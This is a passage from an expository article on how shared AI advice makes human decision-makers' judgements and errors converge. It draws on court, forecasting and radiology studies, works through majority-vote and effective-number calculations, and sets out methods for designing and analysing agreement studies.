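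Judges also departed from the score in a common direction. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 points more likely to receive diversion than older defendants with the same score and the same sentencing guidelines. Youth raised the risk score, but courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) interpret these departures as a sign that judges had other objectives. Low compliance therefore doesn't necessarily mean that judges disagree more with one another.

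### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. This tool scores the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The judge saw the scores and a recommendation only if the case number was even, then decided whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

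The table gives the share of people whom the judge released on a signed promise, calculated from the published counts for 1,891 cases.

| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 79% | 84% |
| Men | 74% | 72% |
| Everyone | 75% | 74% |

The scores had little overall effect. The rates for women and men moved in opposite directions, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

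The judge made harsher decisions in cases with higher risk scores, whether or not the judge saw the scores. The decisions and the scores presumably reflected the same facts, such as a long criminal record, so this match is not evidence that the judge relied on the scores.

Random assignment makes this the strongest court study of whether a tool changes decisions. But it can't show whether judges converge, because Imai and colleagues analyse the decisions as those of a single judge.

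### Forecasters and correlated AI errors

All the judges in a state use one tool, but forecasters can choose between AI models from several companies. This would help keep their judgements independent if the models made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have since been replaced by newer models. Each gave the probability of a "yes" outcome for 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events.

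Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites earlier research in which the correlation between human forecasters' errors was typically 0.1 to 0.3, and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

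That conclusion is too strong, because errors measured this way include the unpredictability of the events. Suppose two people forecast coin tosses, and their probabilities scatter independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their errors would correlate at 0.96, even though the forecasters share no source or bias. The range for human forecasters also comes from different questions, which may have been more or less predictable.

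The direction of the errors is better evidence of shared mistakes. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their mean squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, about twice the Metaculus community's 0.084, so many of their errors were avoidable. Forecasters who consult different models may therefore still pick up the same bias.

To test whether they had done so, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus combines individual forecasts into one community forecast, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023 to see whether the forecast had moved towards the models' answers.

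People's forecasts had moved towards the models' forecast, with a correlation of 0.20, but people and models could both have been moving towards the truth as evidence accumulated. Spiro therefore controlled for how far each forecast had been from the actual outcome. After that adjustment, people's forecasts moved about 2.3% of the distance to the models' forecast, a figure that can be read much like a weight of advice. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the result was not statistically significant. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which makes it only weak evidence that AI had no influence.

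Spiro also found no change in the variance of community forecasts. The test used one community forecast per question and measured how much these forecasts differed across questions, so it does not show whether forecasters answering the same question came to agree more.

A third test compared average human and AI errors in five subject areas, including technology and health. Across these areas, the errors had a correlation of 0.87 before ChatGPT and −0.28 afterwards. The change was not significant, and the later period included only eight technology questions and six health questions. The earlier correlation is more interesting, although it is based on only five subject areas. Spiro suggests that the models learned human biases from their training data.

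### What the records leave out

Real decisions reveal influences that are hard to reproduce in an experiment. Kentucky's judges are elected and may fear blame for a bad release, while participants in an experiment risk little by ignoring advice. Court records also cover years of use, so they can show changes that a short experiment would miss. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the risk score less over time.

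But the records often don't show who saw which advice. Kentucky's records don't include what judges and officials discussed when they set bail. In Virginia, only about 70% of the defendants who seemed eligible for the nonviolent risk score had one. Some of the others were probably not eligible, but courts also sometimes skipped the score, reportedly more often when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

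The forecasting study had no record of anyone's AI use. The models' answers also dated from 2025, so they were only a proxy for any AI advice forecasters might have seen two years earlier. If one forecaster in ten had consulted an AI and moved 30% of the way towards its answer, the average forecast would have moved 3% of the way, which is well within Spiro's confidence interval. The median might have moved less.

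## What convergence does to a group's accuracy

Metaculus combines many people's forecasts into one because their errors partly cancel out. If one forecaster's probability is too high and another's is too low, the average is usually closer to the truth. A majority vote has a similar benefit, since one person's mistake does no harm if most of the others get the case right. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI decisions, points out that this works well only if people's errors are not highly correlated. A shared AI recommendation can make each person more accurate but also make their errors more alike, which can leave the group's joint answer less accurate.

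### Correlated answers and correlated errors

Accurate people agree with one another because they are usually right. Suppose half of all claims are fraudulent, and two reviewers are each right 90% of the time on both kinds of claim, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82% of claims, which gives a kappa of 0.64, so their answers are correlated. But they are both wrong on only 1% of claims, as expected by chance.

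If both reviewers instead copied an AI that is also right 90% of the time, each would be as accurate as before, and kappa would rise to 1. They would both be wrong on 10% of claims, ten times as many as before, and neither could catch the other's mistakes.

Only a comparison with the correct answers, as in the medical reader studies, can show which kind of agreement has grown.

### Three reviewers and a vote

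Suppose three of the insurer's reviewers vote on each claim. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If all three reviewers copy an AI that is right 85% of the time, each reviewer improves by five percentage points and they agree on every claim, but their majority decision is right 85% of the time instead of 89.6%. Over 1,000 claims, each reviewer makes 150 mistakes instead of 200, while the group makes 150 instead of 104. An insurer that tracked only individual accuracy and agreement would see both improve.

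The next table shows what happens when reviewers copy the AI only some of the time. As in the copying model, each reviewer decides separately whether to copy, and the AI's errors are unrelated to the reviewers' own.

| Probability of copying | One reviewer is right | The majority is right | All three agree | They are right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 89.6% | 52% | 98% |
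| 0.1 | 80.5% | 89.9% | 53% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 89.6% | 57% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 87.9% | 66% | 95% |
| 0.75 | 83.8% | 85.9% | 81% | 90% |
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 100% | 85% |

A little copying makes the majority slightly more accurate, because the AI provides information that the reviewers lack and two reviewers rarely copy the same mistake. When the probability of copying exceeds about 0.25, shared errors lower the majority's accuracy by more than the extra information raises it.

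Agreement also becomes less informative. When reviewers work independently and all agree, they are almost certainly right. Sasahara and colleagues give the general formula for n independent advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q:

chance that a unanimous group is right = 1 ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p)ⁿ)

For the three reviewers, this is 64 ÷ 65, or about 98%. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell whether a unanimous group is right or wrong, so anyone who applies this formula to reviewers who copy will trust them too much.

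Disagreement also shows the insurer which claims deserve a closer look, because when the independent reviewers split two to one, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that a majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right about 94% of the time overall but only about 85% of the time when the vote is eight to six. If everyone copies the AI, there are no split votes to act as a warning.

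Three independent reviewers of this quality should split on 48% of claims. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall in splits a "dissent deficit" and treat it as possible evidence that the advisers depend on one another. They first allow for other explanations, since people also disagree less when the questions are easy or some advisers are better than others.

### The effective number of opinions

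For averaged estimates, researchers can express the cost of correlated errors as a number of people. Suppose n people make estimates whose errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is then:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people who would do as well:

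effective number of opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors | 5 people | 20 people | Most that any number of people can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.5, hiring 15 more reviewers would add almost nothing to the first five.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies the formula to nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The same calculation would apply to people with equally correlated errors.

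A low effective number does not always mean a worse average. The formula compares the group with one of its own members, and advice may have made every member more accurate. Suppose five reviewers estimate payouts with independent errors that have a standard deviation of $1,000. An AI's errors have a standard deviation of $500, and everyone gives its estimate the same weight, w. Each reviewer's final error is then:

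(1 − w) × own error + w × AI's error

Averaging the five answers reduces the part that comes from the reviewers but leaves the AI's part as it was.

| Weight on the AI's estimate | Standard deviation of one reviewer's error | Effective number of opinions | Standard deviation of the average's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 5 | $447 |
| 0.44 | $598 | 3.2 | $333 |
| 0.8 | $447 | 1.2 | $410 |
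| 1 | $500 | 1 | $500 |

A reviewer working alone is most accurate when giving the AI's number a weight of 0.8, but the average of five reviewers is most accurate when each gives it a weight of about 0.44. Reviewers who use the weight that is best for their own accuracy therefore rely on the AI too much for the group's. Their average is still more accurate than it would have been without the AI. The group does worse than it would have unaided only if its members adopt the AI's number completely or almost completely.

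### Learning to diagnose lung cancer

People also share mistakes that don't come from an AI, and an AI may correct them. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI assistance does to shared errors among medical trainees at a large teaching hospital in China. The trainees judged whether lung nodules on 30 CT scans were benign or malignant. Tissue samples had confirmed the malignant cases, and three years of follow-up had confirmed the benign ones. The AI was right on 25 of the 30.

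In one of their two studies, He and colleagues randomly assigned 240 trainees to three equal groups:

- a group that never had AI assistance
- a group that had AI assistance on scans 1 to 15 and then lost it
- a group that saw the AI's output only in a training workshop, as a highlighted nodule and a probability of cancer

All the results below come from scans 16 to 30, which everyone read without AI, so they show what people had learned from the AI, not the effect of seeing its advice on screen. To measure group accuracy, He and colleagues used the recorded answers to calculate the majority vote of every possible committee of three within each group. They compared the accuracy of these votes with an independence benchmark, which is the accuracy the same people's votes would reach if their errors were unrelated.

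| | No AI | AI on scans 1–15 | AI in training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's accuracy | 77.8% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| Majority's accuracy | 82.1% | 93.2% | 86.1% |
| Independence benchmark | 87.4% | 95.8% | 91.9% |
| Common-error score | 31.9 | 18.4 | 29.4 |

The common-error score is the average number of other people in the group who got a scan wrong when one person did. It falls whenever people become more accurate, even if their errors are no less alike. With 80 people in each group, unrelated errors would have given scores of about 17.5, 9.7 and 13.9 at the same levels of accuracy, so much of the drop from 31.9 to 18.4 reflects fewer mistakes.

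But errors also became less alike after early assistance. The scores imply an error correlation of roughly 0.23 without AI, 0.13 after early assistance and 0.24 after AI in training. Early assistance also narrowed the gap between the majority's accuracy and the independence benchmark from about 5 percentage points to 2.6. This is good evidence that AI help doesn't always make people err alike.

In the other study, with 336 trainees, shared errors fell even while the AI was on screen. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and majorities 70.5%, which was 5.1 points below the benchmark. With AI assistance during the task, individuals reached 75.5% and majorities 82.6%, only 2.3 points below it. Trainees who had AI assistance in both the workshop and the task did best. Their majorities were right 88.8% of the time, more often than the AI.

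This seems to be because the AI removed more shared errors than it introduced. Unaided majorities called 41.5% of the benign scans malignant, so the trainees must have shared a tendency to see cancer where there was none. With the AI on screen during the task, that figure fell to 13.2%. Majorities missed slightly more cancers with the AI, 21.6% instead of 17.5%, unless the trainees had also had it in the workshop. The trainees also disagreed with the AI's wrong answers about two-thirds of the time.

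AI assistance in training alone had a less clear effect. The common-error score fell a little in both studies, but the gap to the benchmark grew, from 5.1 to 6.4 points in one and from 5.2 to 5.8 in the other. He and colleagues conclude that training with AI makes people's errors more alike. They report that these differences are statistically significant, but the tests compare thousands of simulated committees made up of the same trainees reading the same scans. Running more simulations would make almost any difference significant, and these differences might not appear with a new set of scans.

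### Keeping the AI's answer separate

Instead of showing people the AI's answer, an organisation can collect it separately and count it as one vote. In the method that Berger and colleagues compared with AI advice, a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. With the insurer's earlier figures, where reviewers are right 80% of the time and the AI 85%, there are three ways to reach the right answer:

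| | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| The reviewer and the AI are both right | 0.80 × 0.85 = 68.0% |
| Only the reviewer is right, and the tie-breaker agrees | 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 9.6% |
| Only the AI is right, and the tie-breaker agrees | 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 13.6% |
| Total | 91.2% |

This is more accurate than a majority vote of three independent reviewers, which is right 89.6% of the time, even though only 29% of claims need a second reviewer. The advantage depends on the tie-breaker being independent. If the tie-breaker saw the AI's answer and copied it half of the time, accuracy would fall to 88.1%, and if they always copied it, accuracy would fall to 85%, the same as the AI's own.

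Berger and colleagues tested the method on their ten datasets. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI advice, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received advice. The pairs without advice did better in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled gain of 4.45 points.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because the method needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the AI's advice went to only one person. Some of the gain may therefore come from having an extra opinion rather than from that opinion's independence. Letting the advised person consult a colleague who had also seen the advice would separate the two effects.

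The method beat AI advice by 8 points for people in the least accurate third and by 1.9 points for those in the most accurate third. But when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, people did better with AI advice. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

Using separate answers was also about 12 percentage points less accurate than giving people advice when the AI was wrong, but about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. Keeping people apart prevents copying, but the same cases may still be hard for both the tie-breakers and the AI.

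### When convergence is a gain

Independent opinions make a group more accurate only if someone combines them or uses one to check another, and many organisations do neither. If the insurer sends each claim to a single reviewer, there is no majority vote, and accuracy rises by five percentage points when every reviewer copies the better AI. Similar claims also get more similar decisions. Anyone who sees noise as a fault in itself, particularly in sentencing or benefit decisions, could reasonably accept some loss of accuracy for more equal treatment. But consistency is a weak justification if the AI makes the same mistake about a whole group of people, because none of them could then get a reviewer who saw their case differently.

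Convergence can also be worthwhile when the AI is much more accurate than the group. In the example of three reviewers, copying the AI improves the group's accuracy once the AI is right more than 89.6% of the time. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who tried to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A majority of three such people would be right only about 51.5% of the time, even if their errors were unrelated. Under the same assumption, if one person and the AI answered separately and a second person settled any disagreement, the final answer would be right only about 70% of the time.

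In four of the datasets, some people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. Separate answers were more accurate than this advice in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three, all from the hotel reviews.

The 89.6% threshold also assumes that people's errors are unrelated, which is often untrue. Shared errors lowered the accuracy of the lung-cancer trainees' unaided majorities from a possible 75.6% to 70.5%, so copying an AI would have been more accurate once the AI was right more than 70.5% of the time. A group whose members trained together and make the same mistakes loses less independence by copying an AI.

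### Two people to confirm a match

A rule that requires two people to approve a decision works only to the extent that the second person judges independently. Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act contains such a rule for remote biometric identification, for example when a system compares a face on camera with a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, an organisation may not act on a system's identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

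The rule will not apply to this type of system until 2 December 2027, under the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

Suppose a system proposes 1,000 false matches, and each checker wrongly accepts 10% of them. One checker would let 100 through. If two checkers must both approve a match, they would let 10 through if their errors were unrelated, 55 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and 100 if they always made the same errors. But checkers with unrelated errors also block more genuine matches, because either one can reject a match. If each wrongly rejects 5% of genuine matches, two checkers would block almost 10%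 if their errors were unrelated and 5% if they always made the same errors.

The word "separately" suggests that the checkers should not simply confirm each other's verdict, but the article does not require the organisation to hide one checker's verdict from the other. Recital 73, which explains the purpose of the rule, allows one of the checkers to be the person who operates the system and says that automatic records of the separate verifications could be sufficient. Such records can prove that two people each entered a verification, but not that the second would have noticed a mistake the first had missed.

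Even checkers who never communicate start from the same proposed match, and a close lookalike may fool both. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, repeats the two-person requirement in its guide to human oversight but doesn't explain how to keep the checks independent. To address over-reliance in general, it recommends a mode in which the system makes deliberate errors to test its users. An organisation could use this mode to measure how often both checkers accept the same false match.

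## How to design a study that separates reliance from other causes of agreement

Deliberate errors, like those AESIA recommends, can also help researchers find out why raters who see the same AI advice agree more. Comparing agreement before and after raters start using the AI is rarely enough, because other things usually change at the same time.

### Other reasons for convergence

| Rival cause | Why agreement rises | What separates it from reliance |
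|---|---|---|
| Practice | Raters get better at the task | Randomised order; advice withheld on random cases |
| A second look | Raters correct their own slips | A group that reviews its answers without advice |
| Clearer instructions | The AI arrives together with new definitions or training | The same instructions for everyone; advice withheld on random cases |
| Evidence the AI points to | Raters notice the same detail, then judge it for themselves | Evidence shown without a recommendation; recommendations known to be wrong |
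| A shift in answer frequencies | Raters all start to give one answer more often | Initial answers; advice withheld on random cases |

Radiology researchers have standard precautions against the effects of practice and memory. According to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, readers see images and tests in random order, and often wait at least a month before seeing the same case again. The wait can't replace random order, because readers keep whatever skill they have gained. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a review, found that gaps ranged from one week to six months. Four studies had no gap and let readers revise their answers immediately, and another four didn't report any precaution.

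A group that reviews its answers without advice shows how much of the convergence comes from reconsidering alone. In the apartment study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, very little of it did.

Initial answers show differences that existed before anyone saw the advice. Tomiyama, Yanagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, had six radiologists read 375 chest X-rays with two settings of the same AI, a more sensitive one that flagged more findings and a stricter one that raised fewer false alarms. Among patients without lung opacities (shadows such as nodules), the radiologists correctly reported none in 57.3% of cases with the stricter setting and 52.3% with the more sensitive one. The researchers concluded that the setting can influence how well radiologists perform.

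But the radiologists had also read the X-rays without AI at the start of each session, and those figures were 59.1% and 54.8%. So 4.3 of the 5 percentage points of difference existed before they saw the AI's output. The researchers randomised the order of the two settings, but with only six radiologists, chance differences between sessions can easily remain.

An AI can also point to evidence that raters missed. If it highlights a forged signature, five reviewers may each conclude that the claim is fraudulent. They relied on the AI to find the evidence but made the decision themselves. A study can separate this from reliance on the AI's conclusion by showing some raters only the evidence. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, where 35 medical providers decided on treatment for 12 simulated emergency patients. They sometimes had no AI, sometimes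 an AI summary of the patient's information, and sometimes the summary plus a recommendation, which was occasionally wrong.

Providers made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than without AI. The summary alone was neither significantly better than no AI nor significantly worse than the summary plus recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much the recommendation itself contributed.

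Researchers can test for reliance more sharply by including recommendations they know to be wrong, because practice and better evidence should lead people away from them. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one version of an AI told clinicians which treatment plans to avoid. When it wrongly warned against a high-quality plan, 4.1% of clinicians chose that plan, compared with 15.5% of those without AI. Better judgement would have raised that figure. When the AI rightly warned against a poor plan, the figures were 5.0% and 5.2%. Few clinicians would have chosen that plan anyway, so any influence of the warning would be hard to detect. The wrong recommendations have to be plausible and fairly rare, or raters will stop trusting the system.

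Withholding advice on random cases lets a study compare the same people, with the same practice and instructions, with and without AI. It can also detect a change in how often people give each answer. For example, an AI that recommends paying nearly every claim may convince reviewers that fraud is rare, and they'd then pay more claims even when it gives no advice. Several raters should judge the same case without advice, so that their unaided answers can be compared with each other. A study can do this by splitting raters into two groups and randomly choosing which group sees the advice on each case.

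Withholding advice can change how people treat the advice they do get. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make a series of personal finance decisions. For some participants, the AI withheld advice on randomly chosen decisions, and these participants knew that it advised selectively. Those who considered themselves experts accepted more of the remaining advice than self-rated experts who received advice every time. Participants who didn't consider themselves experts tended to accept less than their counterparts who always received advice. The advice was equally good in both conditions, so its quality can't explain the difference. A study that withholds advice should therefore include a group that always receives it.

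### Different recommendations for the same case

A stronger design gives everyone advice but varies who shares it. Berzak and colleagues' experiment with two parsers was a forerunner, although no two students shared the same advice on a sentence. For the insurer, the steps would be:

1. Obtain two sets of recommendations for the same claims, for example from two AI models of similar quality, and calculate the correlation between them, q.
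2. On each claim, randomly choose which set each reviewer sees, and make both look the same on screen.
3. Sort the pairs of reviewers on each claim into those who saw the same set and those who saw different sets.
4. Calculate the correlation between reviewers' answers separately for same-advice pairs and different-advice pairs.
5. Subtract the correlation for different-advice pairs from the one for same-advice pairs.

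Practice, second looks and instructions affect all the pairs equally, so they can't produce a gap. The copying model shows what does. As before, r is the probability of copying, ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' unaided answers, and c is the correlation between an unaided answer and a recommendation:

| Who copies | Share of claims | Correlation, same advice | Correlation, different advice |
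|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − r)² | ρ | ρ |
| Only one of them | 2r(1 − r) | c | c |
| Both | r² | 1 | q |

If both sets have the same correlation c with unaided answers, the two kinds of pair differ only when both reviewers copy:

gap = r² × (1 − q)

Suppose the correlation is 0.60 for same-advice pairs and 0.51 for different-advice pairs, and q is 0.64. The gap is 0.09, so r² = 0.09 ÷ (1 − 0.64) = 0.25. That gives r = 0.5, which means reviewers copied the AI on half of the claims.

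A before-and-after comparison could have missed the copying completely, because copying can leave agreement between reviewers unchanged. A comparison between pairs of reviewers can detect copying even if agreement doesn't rise.

If one AI recommends "refer" more often than the other, reviewers who see it may also refer more claims than those who see the other. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, offer a version of kappa that allows for this and works with any number of raters:

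cross-kappa = 1 − (disagreement between the two groups on the same case ÷ disagreement between them on randomly paired cases)

Each comparison takes one answer from each group, so agreement within a group doesn't count.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The gap can be too small to measure. When both answers are equally common, a q of 0.64 means that the two sets differ on only 18 out of 100 claims, and only those 18 provide information. If reviewers copied a fifth of the time, the gap would be 0.014. Good AI models often agree even more closely. Berzak and colleagues chose two parsers that produced substantially different output, yet they gave the same dependency and role for 87% of words. Dividing by a small 1 − q also magnifies errors. If q is 0.94 and the gap is 0.015, r is 0.5, but an error of 0.01 in the gap would change r to about 0.29 or 0.65.

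One set of advice may also be closer to what reviewers would answer anyway, in which case pairs who both saw that set will agree more than pairs who both saw the other. In the copying model, giving the two kinds of same-advice pair equal weight corrects for this, because every different-advice pair contains one reviewer for each set. The correction is incomplete if reviewers copy one AI more often than the other.

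The result applies only to claims on which the two AIs differ. These are probably harder than average, and reviewers may copy the AI more on hard claims. If each AI also highlights its own evidence, reviewers who get the same advice also see the same highlights, so the gap in agreement reflects the whole display and not just the recommendation. Showing all reviewers the same highlights, or none, avoids this.

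If the insurer recorded which recommendation each reviewer saw, it can estimate r more directly. On claims where the two sets of recommendations differ, it can compare how often reviewers give the first AI's answer when they see that AI's recommendation and when they see the other's. The difference between the two rates is r, so if they are 75% and 25%, r is 0.5. This method is usually more precise than comparing pairs, but it doesn't show how much of the agreement between people comes from sharing advice.

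Using both methods can show whether reviewers tend to copy on the same claims, which neither method shows alone. If r is 0.5 but the gap between pairs is 0.15 instead of 0.09, dividing the gap by 0.36 gives about 0.42. This is well above the expected 0.25, so the reviewers must have tended to copy on the same claims.

### What to report

A study should report how often raters agree with one another, how often they match the AI, and how often they are right, both with and without advice. It should divide the cases into four groups by whether the AI was right and whether the unaided majority agreed with it. It should also give the frequency of each answer and the kappa for every pair of raters.

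Researchers should use a separate panel to find out which answer most people give without AI. If they use the same initial answers both to find the majority and as the baseline, some majorities will arise by chance, and agreement on those cases will tend to fall when people answer again, even if nobody relies on the AI.

The following dataset is invented. Five reviewers judge 50 claims, see the AI's recommendation for each and answer again. A separate panel judges the same claims and then reviews its answers, both times without advice, and changes almost none. Arrows point from initial to final answers.

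| Invented data | Claims | Pairs of reviewers who agree | Answers that match the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, majority agreed with it | 25 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 80% → 100% |
| AI right, majority disagreed | 10 | 100% → 40% | 0% → 60% | 0% → 60% |
| AI wrong, majority agreed with it | 5 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| AI wrong, majority disagreed | 10 | 100% → 40% | 0% → 60% | 100% → 40% |
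| All claims | 50 | 76% → 76% | 48% → 84% | 62% → 70% |

Every reviewer pays half of the claims both before and after the advice, so chance agreement is 50% and the overall kappa is 0.52 both times. The reviewers switched to the AI's answer in 90 of the 130 cases where they had initially disagreed with it, but someone who looked only at kappa would conclude that the AI had no effect.

Kappa stayed the same because two large changes cancelled out. Agreement rose on the 30 claims where the AI supported the majority and fell on the 20 where it opposed the majority. On those 20 claims, reviewers followed the AI equally often whether it was right or wrong, so they were not picking out its better advice.

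The kappas for separate pairs show who was responsible. Initially, all ten pairs had a kappa of 0.52. Afterwards, four pairs had a kappa of 1 and six had a kappa of 0.20, so the average was still 0.52. Reviewers A, B and C had adopted the AI's answer on every claim, while D and E had adopted it only where it agreed with the majority.

The AI's answer now also determined every majority vote, because A, B and C outvoted the other two. The majority was right on 35 claims both times, though ten of the 35 were different the second time. The group was therefore no more accurate, although individual accuracy had risen by eight percentage points.

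### Uncertainty from raters and cases

The two overall kappas come from the same reviewers and the same claims, so they are not independent. An easy batch of claims, for example, would raise both. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* (Vanbelle, 2017) provides a test for comparing such kappas, Hotelling's T², and an R package for running it, multiagree. One version of the method uses a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the cases, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the kappas for each sample and measures how much they vary together.

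If several cases belong together, such as two X-rays of one patient, the bootstrap should resample whole patients. In Vanbelle's simulations, ignoring such clusters led to far too many false findings of a difference when raters judged cases in the same cluster alike. Small studies can miss even large differences. In one study, two students rated swallowing videos of 20 patients on two occasions, first separately and then together. On one criterion, the kappas between the two occasions were 0.64 and 0.81 for the individual students and 0.93 for their joint ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

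Vanbelle's method treats the raters as fixed, so its results apply only to those people. In the invented data, four reviewers like A and one like D would have had an average kappa of 0.68 after the advice instead of 0.52. Drawing new samples of claims would not show this difference, because the reviewers would stay the same.

*The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) allows for both sources of uncertainty by resampling raters and cases separately and keeping the drawn raters' answers to the drawn cases. Treating every answer as independent can badly understate the uncertainty. If ten raters each judge 100 cases, it captures only about a hundredth of the variance that differences between raters add to an average, such as overall accuracy. No bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, but Owen's overstates the uncertainty only slightly when there are many raters and cases. Researchers who use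 it for agreement have to leave out pairs made up of the same rater drawn twice, because those pairs always agree.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues instead used a statistical model with separate terms for each participant and each apartment. Both sets of terms mattered, so a model with only one set would have been incomplete.

Random assignment allows a simpler test for comparing same-advice and different-advice pairs. The researcher shuffles the record of who saw which set of advice, recalculates the gap in agreement between the two kinds of pairs, and repeats this thousands of times. If reviewers ignored the advice, the real gap should look like a typical shuffled one. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) use the same kind of test to find out whether raters of the same age, gender or ethnicity agree with one another more than with outsiders. They shuffle raters' demographic profiles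 because pairs that share a rater are not independent.

How the study assigns advice determines how much this test can show. If six reviewers each see one AI's advice throughout, three per AI, there are only ten ways to divide them, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. Choosing the AI separately for each reviewer and claim creates far more possible assignments. It also lets the study compare how often the same two reviewers agree when they see the same AI's advice and when they don't.
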